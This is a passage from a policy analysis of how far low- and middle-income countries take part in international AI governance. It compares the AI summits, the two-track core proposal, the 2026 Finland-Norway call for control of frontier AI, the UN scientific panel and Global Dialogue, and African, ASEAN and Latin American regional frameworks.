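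One explanation is that LMICs care more about access than about safety, and India gave them what they wanted. Another is that the United States would not have signed a text about risk. It had refused to sign in Paris. According to Chatham House, it also did not back the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that came out of the Bletchley summit, and sought to remove guardrails on AI development. India also wanted to attract business and keep good relations with both Washington and Beijing. The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first, because several LMICs signed a strongly worded safety statement later in 2026. Comparing the Indian drafts from before and after American comments would settle much of the question.

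### The case for a small core

Velasco and colleagues think the summits should stop trying to do everything with the same group of countries, and propose two tracks. The first would deal with advanced AI, including cross-border risks and regulatory convergence, and would have a fixed core of members. The second would deal with uses of AI in the public interest, such as scientific research, and would be open to more countries. Political declarations would concentrate on the first track.

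Membership of the core would depend on criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over frontier developers, its concentration of experts, and the regulation it has or is developing. On this basis the memo names 16 potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

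China and India are the only LMICs among the 15 core countries, a share of 13%. On the ratio used for the earlier summits, the core scores 0.20, compared with 0.53 for Bletchley. It has no member from Africa or Latin America. The memo also proposes admitting the leading AI companies, perhaps as observers, so OpenAI could attend meetings that exclude Brazil.

There are good reasons to want a small group. A handful of countries are home to the companies that build the most capable models, so an agreement among those countries could cover most of the danger from these models. Small groups also reach agreement faster, since 16 members form only 120 pairs whose differences might hold up a text, compared with 18,528 pairs among 193 members. The paper adds that a clear scope helps, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It also argues that countries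 with fewer resources already have a voice on broader AI questions in global institutions such as the UN, where seats are equal.

This is a strong case if the only aim is to prevent silos among rules for frontier AI, because a safety test that the US, China and the EU all accepted would cover most frontier developers. Such an agreement would do much less to give LMICs a say.

The core members would also choose the host of each summit, and only they could bid. A committee of them could propose guests for the second track. The memo recommends that hosting rotate between regions and gives Africa as an example, but no African country is on its list, so none could bid. The memo does say the criteria need periodic review, and Brazil or Kenya might qualify through its regulation or its experts. Until they do, they would attend as guests, and other countries would plan the meetings.

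This is the basis for the complaint that the second track would be second-class. The memo acknowledges that people could see a selective group as elitist and that core members and guests might come into conflict. It replies that the second track could still produce meaningful results and that the host would set the agenda there. This reply is less persuasive because the two subjects overlap. For example, a safety rule made in the first track might restrict who can download a powerful model, and a hospital in Lagos that relies on that model would learn about the restriction in the second track.

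### The case for a wider table

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a blog post Adan wrote shortly before the Bletchley summit, is an early argument for inclusion. Adan later co-wrote the two-track memo with 28 others; it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

Adan's main argument is that rules agreed by a few countries will probably fail unless many others join later, because the technology spreads. Only a few countries can build the most capable AI today, but the same capabilities become cheaper over time, and many more countries will eventually have them. Some dangers can also spread from a single country. If one government fails to stop the publication of software that helps people design biological weapons, users everywhere can download it.

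A supporter of small groups can accept all of this and still argue for including more countries later. Adan mentions two examples that favour waiting. The EU's data-protection law inspired similar laws abroad, and the global minimum tax on companies began in the OECD and the G20 before more than 130 countries joined. The objection to waiting is that the first text is hard to change. If a few rich countries define the problem as the spread of dangerous technology, a poorer country may see the resulting rules as a way to keep it from developing, and refuse to join.

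Adan's evidence is two failed agreements that rich countries negotiated with little outside involvement, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Exclusion created mistrust in both cases, but the examples are weaker than they appear because opposition inside rich countries did at least as much to stop the agreements. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

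Adan also warned that excluded countries would turn to rival coalitions, and noted that China had announced an AI study group within BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed. That risk is real, but inviting a country does not remove it, because a government can belong to several groups at once. Brazil, India and China all attended Bletchley and remained active in BRICS.

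Expertise is a good reason to give developing countries a say. Many of the people who collect and label data for AI systems work there, and officials there deal with problems that a ministry in Ottawa seldom sees, such as a chatbot that gives poor medical advice in a language few of its developers speak. This knowledge is very useful for deciding whether a test works outside the country that designed it, though less useful for deciding how to test whether a frontier model can evade human control.

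Finally, Adan argues that people should have a say in rules that affect them. This argument does not depend on whether inclusion improves the rules. An efficient core might write good rules and still leave most of the world's governments with no part in the decision. Velasco and colleagues take the point seriously and want the summits to address the Global South's needs, but their plan relies on the core to address them.

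Even a fully open forum might not give poor countries much influence. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* draws on its writer's time at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear agency. Senior officials from developing countries took part in the agency's decisions, but many of those countries had too few scientists and institutions at home to make full use of their formal authority, so they depended on others for the knowledge they needed. Talented students went abroad to train, and weak laboratories and poor career prospects at home discouraged them from returning.

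The essay describes the same pattern in the UN's scientific panel on AI, where it says more than two-thirds of the 40 members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. Counting dual nationals this way is debatable, because a Ghanaian engineer with a Canadian passport may know Ghana's needs very well. The essay also notes that many small island states and smaller African countries missed the General Assembly's vote, and interprets their absence as quiet dissatisfaction. A shortage of staff would explain the absence just as well, and would fit the essay's own argument better.

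Lack of expertise is a poor reason to deny a country a seat, and paying for training is a better response. A government is unlikely to hire AI specialists for negotiations it cannot join, and specialists learn much of the work by taking part. Several small countries could also share a team of experts. The nuclear example mainly shows that seats are not enough and that training takes many years.

### Whether crowded summits can agree on rules

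Chatham House, a London think tank, published its objection to large summits on 18 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. It expected the summit to produce no meaningful agreement on international governance because it had too many participants and agendas. It proposed developing solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings, testing them there, and taking them to the large summits once they had support. It named Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland as countries that could champion the results.

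Chatham House wants small meetings that draw on people from many parts of the world, and some of these meetings could consist entirely of LMICs. The two-track plan proposed by Velasco and colleagues instead has a small core of mostly rich countries. Chatham House also warns that small meetings can reproduce existing inequalities of power, which is likely if the participants with the largest budgets do the preparation.

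Crowding does not fully explain weak texts, though. The Bletchley summit had 28 countries and produced no binding rules, but the G7, with only seven, also settled for a voluntary code of conduct. Chatham House itself gives a second reason: many efforts cannot start without American and Chinese support. Inviting fewer countries would not change that if either government did not want rules. The number of participants probably matters most when the major powers already want an agreement and the remaining work is technical.

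### The call for control of September 2026

The safety agenda that almost disappeared from the New Delhi text returned seven months later, outside the summit series. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI. The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

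- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

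The Finnish-language press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland supplied two of the 22, and one was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries at the launch were:

- **High-income (15):** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.
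- **LMICs (5):** Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye.

The statement remained open to other leaders. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission, based on the Dutch government's version. At the launch, LMICs were a quarter of the countries, which gives a ratio of 0.37, lower than at any summit with LMIC signatories for which the ratio is available. None of the countries at the launch was low-income or from Latin America or South Asia.

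The identities of the five countries are more informative than their number. South Africa and Türkiye had not endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which imposed almost no obligations, yet they signed a call for mandatory testing and possible international oversight. Kenya signed both the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' text on severe risks. These signatures make it hard to argue that developing countries as a group want access to AI and leave safety to rich countries.

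Only seven of the 15 countries in the core that Velasco and colleagues propose had signed. China and India, the core's two LMICs, had not, and neither had the United States, Britain, France or Japan. This can support either side of the dispute over small forums. The LMICs that wanted oversight were all outside the core, so China and India would have represented them badly. But the core is meant to secure agreement among governments with authority over most frontier developers, and some of those governments had not signed.

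Stubb and Støre initiated the statement and the others joined, so the five LMICs' signatures do not show that they influenced the text. The demands are also weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the statement does not specify who would enforce the tests and calls on UN members only to "explore" a new institution.

In November, a smaller group of nine governments and nine companies signed the more detailed *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which is separate from the 2025 summit's statement. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers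 also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training.

These promises are more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration, as supporters of small forums would expect. But they are still only promises, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, thought the text was too weak. Sierra Leone, a low-income country, is the only LMIC among the signatories. None of the five LMICs that signed the September call signed this one, and the list does not show whether France invited them.

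## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Every UN member may attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the United Nations' new forum on AI, without an invitation. The Dialogue first met in July 2026, and a scientific panel of 40 experts supplies it with evidence. It has brought in far more LMICs than any summit, but it has no power to make decisions.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

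The panel and the dialogue come from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. In it, governments took up ideas from the High-level Advisory Body and promised to create both, but left the details for later. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on those details, which took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

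The resolution covers only non-military AI. The panel must publish an annual report that summarizes existing research and helps policymakers without telling them what to do. The Dialogue meets annually for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its seven subjects include capacity gaps and the interoperability of countries' approaches to governing AI.

A draft that the United Nations (2025) released in June, during the negotiations, provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance after the first two Dialogues. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", as one input to a review of the Compact. LMICs had the most to lose from this change, because they could have outvoted richer countries on a resolution.

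The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, supported the outcome anyway. Iraq, speaking for the group, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq added that nobody should take this flexibility as a compromise on the group's main priorities, capacity building and meaningful participation.

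### Who sits on the panel

The UN received more than 2,600 applications for the panel's 40 places, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members for three years. The resolution calls for expertise and a balance of regions and genders. It allows no more than two members with the same nationality or employer, bars UN staff and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

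In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists its members by country. Sorted into the UN's regional groups, they look like this (Türkiye takes part in two groups and counts here as Western, as it does in UN elections):

| Regional group | UN members | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 3 |
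| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Western European and other | 29 | 15 |

The Western group has about one panel member for every two countries, compared with one for every seven in the African group. Seventeen of the 40 members come from LMICs, which gives LMICs a score of 0.64 on the ratio used for the summits, above Bletchley (0.53) but slightly below New Delhi (0.68). Low-income countries are better represented on the panel than at any summit. Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda each have a member, which gives low-income countries a ratio of 0.56, compared with 0.33 in New Delhi.

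These figures measure something different from the summit figures because panel members serve in a personal capacity. A Ugandan scientist on the panel may know what Ugandan hospitals need but does not speak for Uganda's government.

### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the result was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

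The United States objected to the UN's role in AI, although two Americans sit on the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US representative, who called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition.

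Ukraine's complaint was much narrower. It supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Uruguay, which by then spoke for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held at all. China asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

### What the panel wrote about fragmentation

The panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report describes both laws and the wider set of tools for governing AI as "fragmented".

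The panel writes that some countries have introduced AI legislation with "fundamentally contradictory rules and compliance costs", and that governments have no comparable standards for evaluating AI. If so, regulatory silos already exist. But the passage is fairly weak evidence, even though it comes from a panel of 40 experts, because it names no laws that contradict each other and cites only Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field.

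The panel counts more than 40 types of AI governance tools, ranging from binding legislation to companies' own codes of ethics. Most operate inside companies, and few come with a measure of whether they work. The panel lists their effectiveness as a gap in the evidence and may publish a separate brief on it. This gap matters for the debate about regulatory silos because governments that don't know which rules work could agree on a common set that does very little.

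The panel lists the AI summits, standards bodies and industry groups as places where governments, developers and scientists already talk. It calls them all "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for more continuous talks. The panel is a UN body, so it is not a neutral judge of that option. It also repeats the figure of 118 uninvolved countries, which was out of date after the New Delhi summit.

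The report is stronger on language. Tigrinya has between seven and nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and the panel cites a study in which machine translation into Tigrinya changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides" in a sentence telling patients what they had received. A safety test in English would not find this error, so a shared English test would spare developers duplicated work without making Tigrinya speakers safer.

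### The first Dialogue, 6 and 7 July 2026

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, with over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Its country count may include countries that had participants but no official delegation.

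Even if the lower figure is right and all 64 high-income UN members came, about 99 of the delegations must have been from LMICs. No AI summit has involved nearly as many. Only 41 LMICs endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although endorsing a text is harder than attending a meeting.

The discussions had four themes: the opportunities and wider effects of AI; divides in access and capacity; safe and trustworthy AI, including interoperability; and human rights. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that the UN collected 1,532 written submissions before the meeting, more than half of them from Asia and Africa. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

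The meeting did not produce a declaration. The resolution instead asks the two co-chairs to write a summary, and in 2026 these were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw "emerging convergence" on four points, which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
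- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and cooperation should advance "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and make existing initiatives more coherent.

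Speakers in the interoperability session were much more specific. In the United Nations transcript *Thematic discussion 3*, the session's Costa Rican co-chair argued that the world has enough AI principles and needs a common way to prove that people follow them. She proposed "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 Dialogue. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to test AI in many languages. Later they could recognise each other's tests and audits, which would let the company with the loan-scoring program reuse its work.

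Two other speakers disagreed about how hard this would be. A Japanese official said Japan had been comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with one from ASEAN, the group of South-East Asian countries, and had found many more similarities than gaps. A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, described a failed attempt to use AI to match one set of rules to another. "Transparency" appears in both the EU's AI Act and an international standard, but he said the standard requires a model whose decisions people can explain, while the Act requires logs and other evidence.

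Both could be right. Japan was comparing two voluntary frameworks, which tend to be general, whereas Infosys has to comply with each detailed requirement.

The co-chairs' four points include none of Costa Rica's proposed steps.

### Whether every government had an equal seat

The ITU claimed in its press release for the opening that the Dialogue "gives every government an equal seat" and that developing countries would take part with full standing to shape the outcomes. The first claim is formally true. Every UN member could attend, and the two ambassadors in charge were from small countries, one of them an LMIC.

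Speaking time is harder to judge. Governments that wanted to speak in the thematic sessions had to sign up beforehand, and they spoke after the invited panels. The first panel on interoperability had five speakers with three minutes each. The only national governments on it were Japan and the United Arab Emirates, both high-income. Costa Rica, which co-chaired the session, joined the World Bank's high-income group in 2025. This panel may not be typical, and counting speakers across all the transcripts would give a better answer.

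The resolution encourages donors to pay for participants from developing countries but does not oblige anyone to do so. In its account of the Dialogue, the United Nations names four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations (Friedrich Ebert and Heinrich Böll) and Slovakia's foreign ministry. The Böll foundation's money covered travel and up to three nights in Geneva for civil-society experts, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. This support is useful but does not help a ministry that wants to send an AI specialist to join its diplomats there.

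Comparing what developing countries asked for with what the co-chairs recorded is more revealing. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, set out its requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

| The South Centre's request | The co-chairs' four points |
|---|---|
| Stronger partnerships for capacity building | Capacity, "not access alone", and sustained investment |
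| A Global Fund on AI | Investment in general, but no fund |
| Mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology | Access to technology, but no obligation |
| "Interoperability, not uniformity" | Interoperable approaches, but nothing on room for national differences |
| A substantive part in setting standards and evaluations | No specific role |
| National control over data used to train AI | Data only as something that some countries lack |
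| Measurable, financed and auditable outcomes | No amounts, deadlines or audits |

Developing countries made capacity a main subject, as India had in New Delhi, but again got no commitments on it. The co-chairs could only record commitments that governments had made, so the table also reflects what rich countries were willing to offer.

Civil-society groups from the Global South wanted more than the South Centre did. According to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*, two coalitions called for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which richer countries have greater obligations.

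### The money for capacity building

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries pay for computing power, data and skills. He called for it again in Geneva, but it was still only a proposal. The UN's account of the Dialogue, updated after mid-October 2026, gives no amount pledged or paid into such a fund.

Guterres announced a UN-supported network for exchange and cooperation on capacity building. The UN also counts more than 350 "commitments, announcements and initiatives" on its online Partnerships Hub. Because that total treats funded training programmes and press announcements alike, it is a poor measure of how much help has reached LMICs.

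The UN's inventory of its own work, which a UNESCO official presented on the second day, has a similar problem. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the inventory lists 623 initiatives by 66 UN bodies, but only 87 (14%) involve more than one body. AI tools and research products each number about 500, while training and the reporting of results come to 152. A government that needs ten people who can test a medical chatbot would probably benefit more from the training than from another research product.

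The panel and the Dialogue have little secure funding. The resolution calls for the UN to support them from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions for the rest. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Understandably, none is an LMIC, but the panel therefore depends on a few rich donors continuing to give.

### The objections and the replies

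Aneja and Gupta mainly criticize the Dialogue for having no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They argue that researchers and affected communities documented many of AI's harms years ago, and that another place to discuss them is not what less powerful countries need most. They want the Dialogue to set clear expectations for companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure, and to hold regular regional meetings with real influence over its priorities.

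The UN replies that the Dialogue is "not a negotiating forum" by design, so that every country can take part on an equal footing without the constraints of formal negotiation. The argument has merit, because a ministry that cannot respond to a new draft within days is not disadvantaged when there are no drafts. But the design also removes the main advantage LMICs have at the UN, their number of votes, and lets two ambassadors decide what to record.

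The process is also slow. Almost 22 months passed between the Compact and the first Dialogue. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer between annual reports. The panel can publish shorter briefs in the meantime, which should help.

Critics also ask why the world needs another forum. The panel's work clearly overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads and which the panel cites for some of its main conclusions. The UN says the Dialogue connects existing forums and does not compete with them, and one of its Geneva sessions was called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* went further, proposing a single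 framework for the scattered initiatives, with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. That might reduce duplication, but it would need the kind of negotiation that the Dialogue avoids.

American opposition is probably the most serious obstacle. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent from Geneva, or at best peripheral. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser attended and spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty, so "peripheral" is more accurate. Less than two weeks earlier, the United States had hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach. El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, joined Pax Silica at that summit. The US government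 is therefore willing to work with developing countries on AI, but prefers to do so in groups it leads.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among experts held later in July. Several thought the Dialogue had gone fairly well, and more than one called it the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it too abstract. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks.

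### New York, 3 and 4 May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. Saint Kitts and Nevis fills the place for a developing country, but the World Bank classifies it as high-income, so neither co-chair is from an LMIC. The co-chairs have a more important job than their predecessors because they must lead the consultations on the "common understandings", which will be the first chance for governments to agree on a text through the Dialogue.

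The Dialogue may not continue after 2027. The resolution provides for annual meetings but names locations only for 2026 and 2027. It leaves the future of both the Dialogue and the panel to the review of the Compact, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, although the UN calls it a recurring annual event. The panel's members have been appointed until February 2029.

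Guterres, the main advocate of the Global Fund, leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push for it. The Swiss summit is only seven weeks after the New York meeting.

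## Regional bodies and forums led by developing countries

Developing countries write the texts in their own regional bodies, whereas in the UN's Dialogue they have seats but no text to negotiate. Regional meetings cost them less to attend. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a Cambridge University study of regional AI policy by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, quotes the African Union's complaint in 2024 that "most meetings are held in cities in developed countries", which are expensive to travel to. Meeting regionally also lets governments start from their own problems, such as pollution from mines or the lack of AI in local languages.

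### The African Union's strategy

African ministers asked in 2019 for an expert group to develop a common African approach to AI. In July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council, made up of its members' foreign ministers, met in Ghana and endorsed the resulting Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

The strategy has five areas, as Okolo and Raji explain in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026): using AI for development, building skills and infrastructure, reducing risks, bringing government and industry together, and cooperating across borders. Its treatment of risk is the most distinctive part. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous they are, from minimal to unacceptable. The African strategy sorts risks by the kind of harm:

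- **Environmental:** electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' demand for water.
- **System-level:** bias, discrimination and poor data protection.
- **Structural:** unemployment, gender inequality, intellectual property and unequal access to AI.
- **African values:** misinformation, threats to democracy and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

These categories help a government decide which risks need attention, but they don't specify what a company must do. The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk and attaches a list of duties to it. Under the African strategy, the loan-scoring program from the earlier example would raise system-level and perhaps structural risks, but its developer would not have to file anything.

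The African Union's continental AI strategy places no legal duties on member states, though Okolo and Raji write that its guidance could prepare the way for a binding regional instrument. As of July 2025 they counted 13 African countries with a national AI strategy or draft policy, less than a quarter of the African Union's 55 members. Several of these documents, including those of Mauritius and Egypt, are older than the continental strategy, so the strategy cannot have prompted all 13. It set aside 2025 and 2026 for groundwork such as national strategies and fundraising, and that period is now almost over.

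### The Kigali summit and declaration

In April 2025, Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. The summit produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which most African governments backed. The declaration covers skills, data, computing infrastructure, investment and governance. Like the summit declarations, it is not binding.

The declaration's boldest proposal is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and charitable money. An even split among the African Union's members would come to about $1.1 billion each, roughly half of Lesotho's annual economic output. Most of the money would therefore have to come from a few large African economies, from companies or from outside the continent. The declaration set this fundraising target without assigning anyone a share or securing any funds.

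The two African texts also have different standing. The strategy passed through the African Union's own institutions, which can review it and ask members about their progress. The Kigali declaration came from a summit, and its follow-up depends more on whether Rwanda and its partners keep promoting it.

### The ASEAN guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in Singapore in February 2024. The guide is mainly for organisations that develop or deploy AI. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity, and gives practical advice, including on who in a company should be responsible for an AI system and how much human oversight a decision needs. The ministers added a companion guide on generative AI in 2025. Both guides are voluntary for companies, and governments do not have to turn either into law.

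ASEAN works by consensus, which favours voluntary texts because a single government can block anything stronger. But members do not have equal influence on the wording. Much of the 2024 guide's structure comes from the Model AI Governance Framework of Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, which has a well-staffed digital regulator. Most ASEAN members are LMICs, but that does not mean LMICs wrote the guide. Small ministries with only one AI official are at a disadvantage inside regional bodies too.

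### The Santiago Declaration

Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed on the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley summit. Chile hosted the ministers' meeting with UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF, and 20 countries signed the declaration. It calls for AI that respects human rights and reflects the region's languages and cultures, and it draws heavily on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The declaration also started work towards a regional council on AI.

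The signatories promised to cooperate but took on no legal duties. Ministers met again in Montevideo in October 2024 and adopted a roadmap for joint work. The region has no body like the African Union's Executive Council for these ministers to report to, so each meeting depends on a willing host government and on continued help from UNESCO and CAF. A change of government in one or two countries can slow this work considerably.

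### What 327 documents have in common

These texts come from very different institutions, but in the Cambridge study, Turobov and colleagues argue that they agree more than they seem to. The study covers 327 policy documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC and 71 from the G20. APEC is a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, including the United States and China.

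A large language model first assigned passages to themes such as trade or gender equality. The researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They mapped the links between forums and themes, counting a link only if a forum mentioned a theme at least eight times.

All four forums shared ten themes:

1. digital transformation
2. the digital economy
3. transformative AI
4. gender equality
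5. policy development
6. education and skills
7. international cooperation
8. work and labour
9. climate and environmental policy
10. AI strategy and policy

Most of these themes are very broad, and a forum that publishes 70 documents on AI would almost inevitably mention digital transformation eight times. The list also omits regulation, the subject that matters most for regulatory silos. "AI and tech regulation" is among the 15 most common themes only for ASEAN and the African Union, and "AI risks" only for the African Union and the G20. Agreement is therefore strongest on what AI is for and what it might affect, and weaker on rules.

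The sample is also less representative of developing countries than the study implies. Its summary describes a "global majority" with 62% of the world's GDP, but that is APEC's share, which includes the United States, Japan and Canada. The G20 also includes all the G7 countries. It is therefore hard to know whether a theme common to all four forums reflects what LMICs want or what their richer partners put on the agenda. The study also counts Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay as APEC economies, though none is a member.

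### Would one audit be enough?

Turobov and colleagues go beyond the shared themes to argue that the forums use different tools to achieve the same outcomes (functional equivalence). They think diplomats should compare what rules achieve and stop asking other countries to copy their laws. This is sensible advice for negotiators, because insisting on identical wording wastes time if a partner already protects people well.

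The evidence for equivalence is much weaker, though. On bias, for example, the study compares a passage from each forum. The last column of this table gives hypothetical examples of what the company with the loan-scoring program might have to produce if each passage became a rule.

| Forum | Approach to bias | What the company might produce |
|---|---|---|
| APEC | Regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and pilots | Results of a trial |
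| ASEAN | Safeguards by whoever deploys the system | A description of its controls |
| African Union | Closing gender, income and urban-rural gaps | Probably nothing, as the task falls to governments |
| G20 | Varied and representative datasets | A record of its training data |

None of these would replace another. A successful trial in Lima would not show that the training data included farmers in western Kenya, and a perfect record of the data would not show that a bank in Jakarta lets rejected customers appeal. The company could have three or four separate tasks, even though all four forums aim to reduce discrimination.

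The study concludes that the tools differ but "the safety outcome is the same", yet it has no data on outcomes. Its documents contain the forums' recommendations, many of which are optional. The study writes that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards, but the passage it quotes comes from the voluntary guide and says that deployers "should" have them. One of its quotations on gender equality is from a blog on APEC's website. Researchers could test whether outcomes are the same by processing the same thousand loan applications under each set of rules and comparing how often women or rural borrowers are wrongly refused.

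Data governance is an even harder case for the argument. APEC and the G20 want data to move across borders, while under a 2022 African Union framework, a state should protect and control data generated in its own networks. Suppose the company wants to train its program in Singapore on repayment records from Nairobi. The APEC and G20 approach would encourage this, but the African Union's might forbid it. Turobov and colleagues accept that these approaches cannot merge into a single framework, but still call them functionally equivalent because each one solves its members' problems. That is too broad a use of the term, since policies can have opposite results even when each is reasonable.

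APEC, ASEAN and the G20 all recommend some form of experimental regulation, such as trials, pilots or flexible rules, partly because an AI system can change after a regulator has approved it. If Peru and Malaysia ran regulatory sandboxes on the same plan and accepted each other's results, a company operating in both countries would save work. The forums' texts do not require this, but they make it easier for two regulators to propose it.

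### From the Group of Friends to a new organisation

China has become the most active organiser of AI forums for developing countries. In late 2024, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building at the UN. Such a group is an informal circle of diplomats who support a cause. It has no treaty and no power over its members, so joining requires little of a country and shows little more than goodwill.

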